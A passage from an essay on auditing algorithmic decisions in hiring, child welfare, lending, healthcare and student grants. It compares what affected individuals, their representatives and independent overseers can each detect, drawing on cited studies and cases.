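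The department had relied mainly on complaints to decide where to investigate. This is a poor way to enforce a duty to notify people, since an applicant who never received a notice probably doesn't know that a tool rejected her. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But its oversight of its own systems is similarly limited, since as of August 2026 it still relied on city agencies to declare which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

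Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but the law only requires auditors to compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, had bipolar disorder. A faultless audit of that test under the law could have shown equal selection rates for men and women, and for every ethnic group, without revealing anything about applicants with his illness. The audit also wouldn't reveal that the software had misread one woman's employment dates. In 2026 the city council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)), which could at least suggest what else auditors should measure.

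### Two verdicts on one tool

These overseers may have seen too little. If so, auditors of an open system should agree about it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which it introduced in 2016. When somebody calls the county about possible child neglect, the tool uses public records to give the family a risk score from 1 to 20, and a call screener then decides whether to send an investigator. Some of the research on the tool appears to conflict, and Pamuk cites this disagreement as a reason not to rely on transparency.

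In a 2019 evaluation commissioned by the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They found that screeners became somewhat better at identifying children who needed help, and that the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case narrowed. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that if the county had followed the tool's scores alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

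Both results could be correct, because the Stanford evaluation compared the county's performance with and without the tool, while Cheng and her colleagues asked what the tool would do without the screeners. A county deciding whether to keep its current arrangement mostly needs the first result, and one considering spending less on screeners needs the second. But an official could quote either study as the verdict of independent experts, and a resident who read only one would be misled.

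A mother could not have learned from either study that the county had mixed up her record with somebody else's. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers weren't allowed to know the scores. Researchers have studied thousands of families' scores in great detail, but the one person who might notice that a record isn't hers can't see how it affected her.

### Why a complicated model is harder to audit

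An auditor may also be looking at a simplified copy of the system. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this problem with an economic model of a regulator and a lender. The lender builds a formula to predict which borrowers will default, and may have a reason to skew it, for example by underestimating risk so that it can lend more than the regulator would like. The formula may have hundreds of variables, more than the regulator can take in, so the audit reports an approximation with a handful. The lender can then hide the skew in whatever the approximation leaves out.

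Blattner and her colleagues show that a regulator usually does better to allow a complex formula and audit it afterwards than to insist on one simple enough to read in full. A simple formula adapts badly when conditions change, for instance in a recession, and large errors are especially harmful because losses in their model grow with the square of the error. Requiring a simple formula is better when the lender's tilt is large compared with the uncertainty about future conditions.

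How much the audit helps depends on what it examines. Many explanation tools are designed to describe a model's average behaviour as accurately as possible in a few terms. In Ana's scheme, nine claimants in ten have steady pay, so the best short description of the scoring would mostly be about them and might leave out sharp changes in income. Blattner and colleagues instead recommend a targeted audit, which identifies what drives a particular kind of mistake, such as wrongly stopping honest people's benefits. The regulator can prevent the organisation from tilting the model if there is only one way it wants to do so and the audit reports the relevant fact, but some distortion can remain if there are more ways to tilt the model than facts in the report.

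They also find a problem with judging a system purely by its results, which Elanor Taylor thinks is often enough. An honest lender may have many defaults because of a recession. If the regulator punishes it anyway, the lender will protect itself by refusing everyone who looks risky, including many people who would have repaid. So a regulator needs some explanation of why the results were bad before deciding whom to blame, although the people harmed may need help either way.

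The argument favours auditors who know what to suspect, as the regulator in the model does. Other auditors could get suggestions from caterers whose payments have stopped, if the council had told the caterers enough to guess why.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

An auditor who could find a fault may have reasons not to. In most commercial audits, the organisation being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this matters. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some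 of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so it is hard to say how much of the effect was due to the payment alone. Chimney emissions are also easier to remeasure than the fairness of a hiring tool. But if auditors misreport a number that anyone with the right instrument can check, they probably have more freedom to misreport when they must choose which groups to compare and what counts as a mistake.

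Something similar may explain the results in New York. The city's staff and the Comptroller's had much the same evidence about the 32 companies but reached very different totals, and the Comptroller had no stake in showing that the city enforced its law well. A public body can be independent of the employers it checks and still be reluctant to find that its own checks aren't working, so someone needs to audit the overseer too.

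An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, share Kroll and colleagues' doubts about testing a system only from the outside, and argue that auditors should also see the records of how its developers built it. Even those records wouldn't show whether the wages on Ana's file were right. A council could improve the audit by letting the auditor telephone fifty claimants whose benefits it had stopped and ask whether their figures were right. The claimants would then learn what was on their files, which is much of what defenders of a personal explanation want.

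### Faults that no patient or student could see

Auditors with good access can find errors that no amount of explaining to individuals would uncover. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care based on the predicted cost of their treatment. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one hospital's scores and its patients' medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

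A Black patient who missed out couldn't have discovered the bias from an honest explanation of her score. Her file might have been entirely correct, including the cost of her past treatment. If the hospital had told her that the program predicted low costs for her care, she might even have been pleased. The researchers found the bias by comparing how ill thousands of patients with the same score were, which they could do only because they had records of both the scores and the patients' health.

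In a later Dutch case, the agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile included age, type of education and distance to the parents' home, but not ethnicity. The case began in 2023, when journalists learned from lawyers defending accused students that almost all their clients came from migrant families. Auditors then confirmed the pattern with national statistics, and in 2024 the government admitted indirect discrimination and promised to repay more than 10,000 students.

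Each student knew whether he lived in his rented room, and with a lawyer he might prove it, but his own file would not have shown him the pattern in the agency's choices. The lawyers were what Vredenburgh calls a collecting point, but they represented only the students who had challenged the agency, so they couldn't tell how it had chosen everybody else. The auditors could find that out once somebody had given them a reason to check.

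### Which errors each can find

The table describes a case in which the affected person has received the facts and main reasons behind the decision about her, and the overseer is independent and has full access to the organisation's records. In practice, many affected people receive less information, and many overseers have less independence or access.

| Error | Affected person | Representative with many clients | Overseer |
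|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact on one file, such as pay entered twice | Usually, and often at once | Yes, with the client's documents | Seldom, without outside records or a complaint |
| A relevant fact missing from the file | Often, if she knows it matters | Yes, by asking the right questions | Rarely |
| A method that gets many people's facts wrong, such as averaging | In her own case | Yes, once enough clients come in | Yes, by checking a sample against real records |
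| A rule that is unlawful | Seldom without advice | Yes | Yes, if it asks the question |
| A rule that treats a group unfairly | Rarely more than a suspicion | Sometimes | Yes, if the records identify the group |
| A favour to somebody who didn't qualify | No | No | Yes, by comparing files |

Karlan and Kugelberg describe the errors that only an individual explanation would catch as rare and scattered. This fits the first two rows fairly well, but scattered errors are also hard for an auditor to find. If every clerk made the same typing mistake in March, an auditor would probably notice. Twenty unrelated mistakes among 10,000 claims leave no pattern, and the 20 claimants are the people who could most easily recognise them.

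Overseers have an equally clear advantage in the last two rows. Telling every claimant the council's reasons wouldn't reveal the threefold gap unless somebody collected the answers.

Some errors are hidden from both affected people and overseers. An employer's software may reject a woman who would have been the best person for the job, even though her file is accurate and the software selects men and women at equal rates. Because the employer didn't hire her, she can't prove how well she would have done, and an auditor has no record of her work to compare with the software's prediction. The employer could discover such errors only by sometimes hiring people its software had rejected.
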